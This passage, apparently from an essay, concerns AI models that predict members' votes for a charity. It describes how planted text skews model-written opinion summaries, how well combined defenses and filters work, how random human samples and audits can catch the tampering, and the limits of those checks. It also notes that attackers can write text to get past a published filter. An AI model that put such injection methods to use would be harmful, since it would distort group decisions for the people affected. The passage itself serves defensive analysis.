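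Opinion was easiest to distort when it was evenly balanced or unclear. When the original summary was ambiguous, planted text favoring the policy changed it to support 79% of the time, compared with 58% when the original summary opposed the policy. If votes work the same way, tampering will be most effective on close questions, where it takes the fewest changed votes to alter the result.

The researchers then combined several defenses for one small model. They filtered out suspicious text, reduced each opinion to a position with a few reasons, and trained the model to count the positions before writing. This lowered the share of distorted summaries from 58% to 20%. The filter alone lowered it only to 48%, even though it caught more than 99% of the planted texts. The full set of defenses also changed about 15% of the summaries when nobody had tampered with anything. Larger models may do better,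 but attackers can study a published filter and write text to get past it.

A live sample gives some protection even if nobody recognizes the attack. Suppose planted text raises the predicted support for the van from 52% to 80% among all raters, and from 52.5% to 80.5% among the 400. The correction is now 46.5 − 80.5 = −34 points, so the estimate is still 80 − 34 = 46%. But its margin of error grows from 3.0 points to at least 4.6, so the models hardly help.

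This check works only if the tampering affects the sampled people's models as much as everyone else's. An attacker who knows who is in the sample could leave those models alone and change the rest, so the charity should record all the predictions before drawing the sample. An attacker could also make the models so confident that the charity never returns the question to the people, which is a good reason to check some questions at random. Sampling won't help if the planted text contains a false claim that also deceives people.

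### What an audit can establish

After asking the 400, the charity knows roughly how many raters would accept the van, as long as those who answered are typical of the rest. It doesn't know how well the models will do on the next question. Hullman and colleagues describe extending such a check by defining a set of cases in advance and testing a random selection of them. The charity could list all of a year's bread and milk deliveries and check one in twenty. Each rater would then answer about one question every five days, and the results would apply to the whole list, but not to the van, which isn't on it.

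The charity also can't learn from the audit which of the other 9,600 predictions are wrong. Moving the total from 52% to 46% removes 600 yes votes without identifying 600 raters whose votes should change. Zhang and Ma tried correcting individual twins by measuring their typical errors on one group of people and subtracting those errors from the answers predicted for others. This may bring predictions closer to people's answers on average, but it can't reveal that a particular rater is an exception. Raters who can inspect their own predicted votes may find mistakes that an audit misses.

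Even a perfect audit couldn't give the models authority to vote, just as a good opinion poll can't pass a law. The correction also changes who has influence. If one of the 400 changes her answer, the estimate moves by a quarter of a percentage point, as much as if 25 predicted votes had changed, while a rater outside the sample can't move it. The members could agree to be bound by a random sample, as some groups let a jury decide.

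Models can also help a group reach a result using only real votes. Shah and Yu (2026) point out in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* that nobody can be certain of the majority between two options without answers from at least half the voters. The van is certain to lose only once 5,001 of the 10,000 raters have said no. If the charity asked people in random order, it would need about 9,300 answers to get there. If it started with the raters whose models predict a no, and the models were as accurate as in the sample, it would need only about 7,400. The models would affect only the order of asking, and the raters the charity didn't reach couldn't have changed the result.
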